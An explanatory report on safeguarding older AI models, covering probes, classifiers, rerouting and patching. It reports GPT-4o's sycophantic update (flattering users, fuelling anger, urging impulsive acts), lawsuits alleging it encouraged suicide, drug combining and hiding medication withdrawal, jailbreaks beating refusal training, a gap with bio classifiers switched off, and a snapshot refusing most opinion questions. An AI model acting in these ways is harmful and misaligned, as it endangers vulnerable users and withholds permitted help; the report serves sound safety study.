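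A probe doesn't transfer this way. For each token, it multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned numbers, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm. Those numbers correspond to positions inside one model. Another model may have more layers, and even in a model of the same size, the same position will carry different information.

A developer building a probe for an older model can reuse the written training examples but must run them through that model and record its activations. The developer then trains the probe, sets a threshold and tests the result. The software serving the model must also pass the activations to the probe as the model generates each answer, and older software may not do this.

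The training is often relatively quick, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training examples. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger it, and they used activations from every layer because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so a developer would need to check carefully for this problem on an older model that scientists use.

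Testing against skilled attackers takes more effort. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before making a significant change to its classifiers. A company with ten older models would have to either repeat that test for each model's probe or accept weaker evidence for some of them.

A trained probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The external classifier accounted for most of the computation in their final system, even though it processed only a small share of the traffic.

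Without a probe, the developer can use two external classifiers instead, which cost about eight times as much to run in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. This may still be the better choice for an older model with little traffic, since the extra computing could cost less than building and testing a probe. For a busy older model, the probe is likely to cost less overall.

An external classifier adds a larger percentage to the running cost of a small model than to that of a large one, because it does the same amount of work for both. A classifier built from Haiku and applied to every token could cost nearly as much to run as a Haiku-sized model.

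### Filters on cloud platforms

A cloud company can put the same text filter around many developers' models, including older ones. If the filter is on by default, it covers every customer of an older model at once. Otherwise it covers only customers who switch it on, and a company running an old product with no engineers assigned to it may never do so.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service backs up its automated filters with human review. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated system is not confident enough or the context is complicated. The Forum does not say which filters Microsoft, Amazon or Google apply by default to each older model in their catalogues.

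Google and Meta also publish classifiers that others can run. Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights), and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Either can screen text for an older open-weight model if whoever runs the model installs the classifier and pays for the computing.

Developers that sell a model through several clouds need their own classifiers to work on each. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, then checks whether all three block the same content. This can reveal a classifier that is missing from one of them. The tests would reveal a classifier missing from an older model on all three only if Anthropic ran them on that model separately.

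### Which older models have classifiers

Anthropic has published the level of protection on its older models, which it sorts into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline and includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, including real-time classifiers aimed at chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that all its models had been under the ASL-2 baseline until then. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had decided the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the new protections.

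Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 classified the models it was then serving:

| Model | Anthropic's description | Protection level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Current | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | "Legacy" | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Current | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 | "Legacy" | ASL-2 |

Whether a model had classifier protection depended on its capability, not its age. Two models that Anthropic called legacy had ASL-3 protection, while Haiku 4.5, a current model, did not. Anthropic also reported changing its classifiers repeatedly to make them cheaper and more robust, but it did not specify whether every improvement reached every guarded model.

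Anthropic left the ASL-2 models without these classifiers because it judged that those models could give an attacker little help even without any safeguards. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had a model without safeguards scored 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Opus 4 improved the score by a factor of 2.53, still below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Anthropic protected Opus 4 anyway because it could not rule out the danger.

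Some ASL-2 models came closer to the ASL-3 threshold on other tests. On one virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8. Anthropic acknowledges that many well-known universal jailbreaks can overcome the refusal training of models without classifiers. Its case for not adding classifiers to these models therefore rests almost entirely on their limited abilities, and would weaken if new tools or techniques made them more useful to attackers.

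Anthropic's February report lists no real-time classifier among the protections for ASL-2 models such as Sonnet 4. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the omission, because Cunningham and colleagues had already trained a probe for Sonnet 4 that caught almost as many attacks as their classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

The record for cybersecurity is less complete. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) states that the company's generally released models ship with classifiers. That statement covers models at release, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic has added its newer cyber classifiers to older models.

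Other developers use similar systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI screens for dangerous topics with a light filter, then applies a classifier that uses more compute where needed. They describe the design but not which older models it covers.

### Gaps for particular users

A model's classifiers may not apply to every user. Anthropic exempts some customers whose legitimate work would trigger the filters. In February 2026 these included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and US government users with security clearances on isolated networks. A few hundred other people also had exemptions.

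Anthropic later discovered a much larger, unintended gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the biological classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

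Anthropic then used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' side of those conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clear misuse.

This is reasonable evidence against widespread abuse, but Sonnet 5 could have missed disguised requests, and staff did not read the transcripts it classified as harmless. The February report had listed the guarded models without considering the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low and said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web said that no rival had published anything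 comparable about its own safeguards.

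## Rerouting conversations away from an older model: GPT-4o

When a service flags a message, it can send the message to another model instead of refusing to answer. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in September 2025. At the time, many people were still choosing GPT-4o, released in May 2024, over its successor.

### How rerouting works

When someone selects an older model and sends it a message, a detector first scores the message for signs of distress or some other sensitive subject. If the score is low, the older model answers as usual. If the score passes a threshold, the service sends the message, normally with the conversation so far, to a newer model that handles the subject better. The detector scores each message separately, so the older model may answer the next one.

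Rerouting doesn't change the older model's weights, so it makes the service safer only for the messages that the detector catches. If the older model answered 20% of distressed messages badly and the newer one 10%, a detector that caught 80% of distressed messages would lower the overall rate of bad answers to 12%. A detector that caught only 30% would lower it to 17%, or to 14% if the newer model never made a mistake.

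A detector that reads messages one at a time can miss a danger that builds up over a conversation. For example, someone might mention suicide early on and later ask a question that looks ordinary by itself. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. To help catch such cases, ChatGPT can use "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier messages. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

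### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In the model's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each involving new training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Another update, which reached all users by 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

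OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers using several reward signals and trains the model to produce answers that score higher. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

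OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

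The rollback worked because the fault was new and OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o. It could not fix weaknesses that the earlier version already had. In November 2025, months after the rollback, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and argued that it was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions (VentureBeat, 2025).

### Removal and return in August 2025

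When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default and removed users' usual access to it. Users objected under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had treated GPT-4o as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, and others had built their work around it. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

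Some of the anger was about a router that had nothing to do with safety. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models, and this router chose between faster and more careful ones for each task. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users disliked losing control and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI also had to fix faults in the routing.

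OpenAI therefore already had a system for moving messages between models when it turned to safety routing, but many users distrusted it. The company was also again offering GPT-4o to people who were strongly attached to the model, some of whom relied on it for emotional support.

### Safety routing in September 2025

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend more time working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said it was making the change because its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

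Users noticed the switching later that month. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded the explanation from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Routing happened message by message, and any switch away from the default model was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

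The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this covered far more than the "acute distress" mentioned in the first announcement. Users also identified two models receiving the rerouted conversations, which they called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and "gpt-5-a-t-mini". The second appeared to receive requests for something potentially illegal.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It published the results on 27 October in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a longer post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Both say the work reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, but this figure is for the updated default model and does not show that GPT-4o improved.

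OpenAI's three kinds of evidence use different comparisons:

| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired responses in live traffic | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% (n=677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% (n=630) |
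| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% (n=507) |

The headline claim comes from the live-traffic estimates. These are the most relevant to ordinary use, but OpenAI gives no sample size for them and used its own definitions of a desirable answer. It also warns that the conversations being measured are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly change the results.

The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject, and language models graded the answers against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled poorly, which partly explains the August model's low scores. On emotional reliance, the failure rate fell by about 95% in the tests, compared with 80% in live traffic.

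Only the clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. These psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated model. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. Other comparisons used the earlier GPT-5 as the baseline. This change of baseline is easy to miss, and heise's *ChatGPT* called the reason for it unclear.

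The update made some results slightly worse. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 49% to 52%. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, although most other safety scores improved.

Neither document includes a test of the router. OpenAI does not report what share of distressed messages the router caught or how many harmless ones it diverted. The 65% fall for self-harm might partly reflect the router, because OpenAI attributes the fall to both the improved model and "additional safeguards" without separating their effects.

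As a rough estimate from the clinicians' results, undesired responses would fall by about 52% if the router sent every difficult self-harm conversation that began with GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5. If the router caught only half of those conversations, and the ones it caught were typical, the fall would be about 26%. These figures could differ if a reasoning model answered instead.

### An independent comparison with newer models

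*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o through the API, where ChatGPT's router did not apply. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, including ones about suicidal thoughts, panic attacks and attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o and two later models, and a language model scored every answer from 1 to 10.

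GPT-4o averaged 8.41 on recognising a crisis, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20. GPT-4o's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.26 compared with 1.03. The gap was much wider at some points, such as when a user posing as a minor began to disclose self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 at that point, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in that scenario.

GPT-4o did better at avoiding unsafe advice, averaging 9.70 against 9.28 for GPT-5-mini. In the conversation about panic attacks, the scores were 9.68 and 7.64. Keeman and Keeman concluded that the newer models detected danger more reliably but too readily gave advice that should come from a professional.

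This suggests that sending someone in immediate danger to a newer model probably helps, but sending every emotional conversation there could replace cautious answers with worse ones. The evidence is indirect because Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, and not the special versions of GPT-5 that received rerouted messages. They also relied on scripted users and automated scoring.

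### Arguments for and against rerouting

The best reason for rerouting is speed. OpenAI began testing the router less than four weeks after announcing it, and did not have to retrain GPT-4o or remove it again. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A safer default model would not have helped those who had chosen GPT-4o unless they switched to it.

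Critics objected that OpenAI did not tell users when it switched models. Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a change. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a classifier sends their request to another model. There may be a case for not notifying distressed users, who could take the notice as a rejection, but Turley did not make that case in his explanation. OpenAI could also have explained the system to all users before testing it.

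People who had campaigned for GPT-4o's return also complained that the router overrode the choice OpenAI had just given back to them. The switch was brief, but an abrupt change of manner can upset someone who is attached to a chatbot. Keeman and Keeman cite research on Replika, a companion app, whose users reported feeling loss and betrayal after an update changed its behaviour. Roon saw the attachment as part of the problem, because a model that is very good at pleasing people will attract defenders whether or not it is good for them. That is a reasonable argument for intervening when somebody is in danger, but a weaker one for diverting an adult who wants to talk about an ordinary bad day.

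Keeman and Keeman also found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and the newer models, whose scores averaged between 8.73 and 8.83. This casts doubt on the claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. Users may still have lost something they valued, because a clinical empathy score may not measure the tone and rhythm they were used to.

False alarms were the most practical complaint. The Decoder described one user's tests, in which the router often diverted harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Nairametrics quoted another user's social media complaint that even discussing Airbnb triggered flags on GPT-4o but never on two other models. These are individual accounts, and the flags in the second could have come from a filter other than the router.

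Frequent false positives would not be surprising. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those 500 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would reroute 450 of them and about 5,000 others. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to detect such rare conversations.

Rerouting a conversation by mistake does less harm than refusing to answer by mistake, because the user still gets a reply. That is a good reason to make a detector for suicide risk sensitive. But someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner could lose that manner when rerouted, and OpenAI has not published figures showing how often this happened.

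### Retirement from ChatGPT and continued API access

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), OpenAI explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). Existing conversations moved to newer models. Retirement therefore moved every message away from GPT-4o, while the router had moved only some, and it removed the risk that a detector would miss a message that needed rerouting.

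The API followed a different schedule. OpenAI planned to withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name that pointed to the version of the model used in ChatGPT, on 16 February 2026. Two fixed snapshots from August and November 2024 remained available. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that both would shut down on 14 January 2027 and recommended the newer gpt-6-luna as the replacement. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it shuts down.

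GPT-4o will have remained available through the API for 11 months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. The fixed snapshots predate the sycophantic update of April 2025, so customers using them did not receive it. Those using chatgpt-4o-latest presumably received both the update and the rollback.

OpenAI announced its safety router as a feature of ChatGPT, so people who used GPT-4o through another company's app depended on the model's own training and whatever protections that company had added. The company could write a protective system prompt, screen messages with a classifier or build its own router, but a small company might do none of these. The score of 3.6 for recognising a minor's self-harm in Keeman and Keeman's test gives some idea of the result, because the test used only a short system prompt asking the model to be warm, helpful and honest about its limitations.

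A person who missed GPT-4o after February 2026 could look for an app that still offered it through the API. If that app had no safeguards of its own, the person would be using a model from the same family with less protection than in ChatGPT.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Bereaved families and some surviving users have sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o encouraged suicide, delusions or dangerous behaviour. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that a group of these cases be coordinated, which lets one court handle their shared legal questions and evidence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination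 does not mean that the court has accepted the claims.

By June the proceeding included at least 18 suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more on 16 October and expected them to join the proceeding. A related federal case, over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is also continuing. A state court was already hearing a suit over his mother's death, but in April a judge ruled that this alone was not reason enough to dismiss the federal case, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reported. Whether OpenAI is legally responsible remains undecided, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the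 San Francisco families as still waiting for an answer.

Several of the alleged harms happened before the safety router existed. Alice Carrier, whose mother says that ChatGPT validated her suicidal thoughts, died in July 2025. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, claim that in May 2025 GPT-4o advised him to combine drugs. They also allege in their complaint that ChatGPT had refused to discuss drug use with him until GPT-4o arrived in 2024, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. If so, the newer model was more dangerous on that subject, and a router that assumed newer models were safer would have made things worse.

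Bowen Wan died on 12 February 2026, more than four months after OpenAI began testing the router and one day before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. A system trained to detect emotional distress could easily miss calm questions about medication. Her parents argue that OpenAI should have made prescription advice off-limits, as it had done for reproducing copyrighted text.

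OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it had since discontinued. It gave a similar reply about Nelson, adding that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with help from mental health experts. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, but developers could still use its snapshots through the API. OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it in October 2026.

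### Sending flagged requests to an older model

Anthropic reroutes in the opposite direction, sending flagged cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The direction depends on the danger being addressed, since OpenAI wanted a model that would respond better to a vulnerable person and Anthropic wanted one less able to help an attacker.

An older model can be a useful fallback because it still answers many harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake. But it offers little protection if it can also do the dangerous task, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.8. The developer therefore has to test the older model on the requests rerouted from the newer one and keep its safeguards up to date.

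This arrangement also gives a developer a reason to keep an older model running. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that routing lets companies keep getting value from models they have already paid to train. But if the fallback model is due for retirement, the developer must find a replacement and repeat the tests before switching the fallback off.

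## Changing the model itself, hosted or downloaded

Classifiers and rerouting don't change the answers an older model generates. To change those answers, a developer can write a new system prompt, train the model further, attach a small set of extra weights, try to remove dangerous knowledge, or adjust the model's activations as it runs. A developer can do any of these years after release.

### Five ways to change a model's behaviour

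A new system prompt is the quickest option. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a short prompt telling three models to generate safe responses. The models had complied with 68% to 70% of harmful requests, and the prompt reduced this to 28% for one model, 40% for another and 57% for the third. Every jailbreak attack still succeeded with the prompt in place. A longer prompt on a recent commercial model would probably do better, but the test shows why developers rarely rely on a prompt alone.

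Further safety training is fine-tuning aimed at safer answers, so it requires access to all the weights and the computing power to train them. Because the same weights produce every answer, training a model to refuse weapons questions can also change how it summarises a contract. The result lasts until somebody trains the model again. Only the developer can retrain a hosted model, unless it sells fine-tuning to customers, but anyone can retrain a downloaded copy. Arif and colleagues made their three vulnerable models by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, which taught the models to comply with dangerous ones too.

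Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of training that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The developer can store the correction in a separate file and remove it if something goes wrong, or merge it into the weights to make a new version of the model. Although the correction is small, it can change any answer because it alters the calculations inside the model.

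Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, instead of teaching the model to withhold it. The developer typically trains the model to do badly on the dangerous subject while keeping its performance on other subjects. Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so the model may also get worse at explaining vaccines. Developers also can't easily tell whether the knowledge is gone, because a model that fails a test may still contain it and have lost only the usual way of retrieving it. Fine-tuning can sometimes restore that access, so unlearning is more dependable on a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune.

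Steering changes the model's activations as it generates an answer. A developer might record the activations on requests the model refuses and on requests it answers, subtract the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones, and add the difference during later conversations to make refusal more likely. This takes little or no training. But the serving software must be able to alter activations, not just read them as the probes that Anthropic tested do. A correction that is always on can also affect harmless answers, and the developer has to compute a new correction for each model.

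| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can break | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text sent to the model | Writing and testing the prompt, plus extra tokens in every request | Tone, and harmless tasks that the wording covers by mistake | Weak against jailbreaks; anyone running a copy can delete it |
| Further safety training | All the weights | Training, then retesting the whole model | Any task | Lasts on a hosted model; fine-tuning can undo it on a copy |
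| LoRA | The weights and the software that runs them | Less training, but much the same retesting | Any task | Lasts while attached or merged; fine-tuning can undo it |
| Unlearning | All the weights | Training, plus attempts to recover the knowledge | Nearby subjects | Uncertain, because the knowledge may come back |
| Steering | Activations while the model runs | Changes to the serving software | Any answer, if the correction is always on | Lasts only while the software applies it |

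### Safety policy patching

Arif and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research proposed a sixth method for the period between major releases. Their "safety policy patch" works like a system prompt made of numbers instead of words. It steers an old model toward the behaviour of a safer "reference" model.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The patch is a set of 50 learned embeddings that the software places before the user's message. Together they contain 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the model's weight count. The learned embeddings don't have to match real words, so training can find combinations that nobody could type.

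The developer trains the patch as follows:

1. Start with the embeddings of a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses".
2. Send a set of prompts to the reference model and save its answers.
3. Train the patch so that the old model gives those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, but only the 204,800 numbers in the patch change.
4. Pair safe answers from the reference with unsafe answers from the old model to the same prompts. Discard a pair if the "safe" answer is still unsafe or the difference between the two is small.
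5. Train the patch again on these pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO compares the patched model with the unpatched one. For each pair it calculates:

r = log(P₁(safe) / P₀(safe)) − log(P₁(unsafe) / P₀(unsafe))

P₁ is the probability the patched model gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability the unpatched model gives it. If the patch doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, r is about 1.39. Training minimises the loss −log σ(βr), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1 in the main experiments. The loss falls as r rises, so training raises the probability of the safe answer relative to that of the unsafe one.

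Both rounds of training were necessary. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced fluent text that was almost as toxic as before, while DPO alone cut toxicity but made the writing much worse. The share of prompts that produced no toxic answers was 82% when training started from a written instruction and 34% when it started from random numbers.

Making the patch requires only text from the reference model, so the reference can be another company's model behind an API. It requires more direct access to the old model, because training has to trace errors back through that model's weights, even though it doesn't change them. Ordinary API customers therefore can't make a patch for a hosted model. They couldn't install one either, because the API accepts only text, not embeddings.

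### What the patch achieved

Arif and colleagues tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. They compared each patched model with the unmodified model, the same model with a written instruction, and the safer reference. For toxicity, they gave each model prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, generated 25 answers to each prompt, and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic answer. For harmful requests, they counted how many of 320 got an unsafe answer.

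| Test and model | Unmodified | Written instruction | Patch | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

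The patches also stopped all the jailbreaks in another test, which used three kinds of attack. The reference didn't have to come from the same family as the old model. In another toxicity test on Llama-2-7B, 8.3% of prompts still produced toxic text with a patch trained on answers from Aya-23, compared with 18.3% with a patch trained on Llama-2's own safer version.

The patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours to train (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with about 96 for the safer Llama-2-7B. This saves computing time only if a safe reference model already exists, since someone has to train that model too. The patch's small size is a stronger advantage. The file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model, so a company running copies on phones or in remote offices could update them quickly.

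LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch, but it added about 200 times as many numbers to the model. It also slowed the model by 24%, while the patch slowed it by 2.5%. A developer can avoid most of LoRA's slowdown by merging the correction into the weights, but the correction is then no longer a small file that is easy to remove.

### What the patch broke

The toxicity patch had little effect on general knowledge in the two Llama models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23-8B fell further, from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. A customer who used Aya for security questions would have good reason to reject that update.

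Exam scores can also miss damage to ordinary writing. Arif and colleagues asked Vicuna-7B to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The unpatched model wrote about the colour and the collection. The gender-bias patch removed the gendered words, but it also removed most of the connection to the prompts. The patched model gave nearly the same answer to both, describing a friend who was social, outgoing and eager to learn.

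On Vicuna-13B, the bias patch eliminated gendered words from the answers, but the measured imbalance between the probabilities of male and female words fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. The patch seems to have steered the model away from gendered words without making it much less biased, so the bias could return in a task that requires a pronoun.

The perfect scores on harmful requests deserve some caution. The researchers don't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. They also used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select the training pairs and to judge the results, so the patch may partly have learned to produce whatever Llama Guard 3 rates as safe. Testing with a separate judge and with harmless questions that sound dangerous would make the result much more convincing.

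Combining patches made them less effective at reducing toxicity. With the toxicity patch alone, Llama-2-7B gave toxic answers to 43% of prompts in this experiment, far more than the 12.5% in the main comparison, although both used 25 answers per prompt from the same benchmark. When the researchers trained that patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic share rose to 58%, even with old toxicity examples mixed in. When they instead kept the first patch and added a second, it rose to 83%. After a third round of training, for harmful requests, the share reached 85% with a single patch and 93% with three in a row. Averaging separate patches removed almost all the benefit.

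The paper concludes that simple concatenation combines several patches, but these results contradict that. An older model may need a new fix every few months. After each one, the developer would have to retest every earlier fix, and might find that the new one had undone most of them.

The experiments all used open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion weights, none running in a commercial service. A developer of a hosted model could add a patch in its serving software, where users couldn't remove it. But the patch would have to work alongside customers' system prompts, long conversations and outside tools, which the experiments did not cover. The patch could also conflict with promises to customers. For example, Anthropic promises not to change the configuration behind an existing model ID, and a learned prefix could reasonably count as configuration.

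### When a safety update breaks a customer's product

In software engineering, a regression occurs when an update breaks something that used to work. Regressions are hard to find in a language model because there is no list of features to check. A customer may depend on something the developer never thought of as a feature, such as an answer that contains only code.

The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The June snapshot of GPT-4 was clearly safer on a set of 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. It answered 5% of them, compared with 21% for the March snapshot. With a popular jailbreak added, it answered 31%, compared with 78%.

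It was also less useful in some ways. In March, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, but in June it answered only 22.1%, often responding that it had no personal opinions. A researcher using it to simulate survey responses would have lost most of the data. Its refusals also became shorter and explained less about what was wrong with the request. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but they could not separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes between the snapshots.

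Small changes in format caused some of the worst problems. The researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and reply with only code. The share of its answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% passed. The code had improved, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed far more often.

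Average scores can hide this sort of change. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that had checked the March answers one by one would have had to check them again.

### The dispute over prime numbers

The study became famous for its maths test, which was also its weakest part. In the first version, models had to judge whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June.

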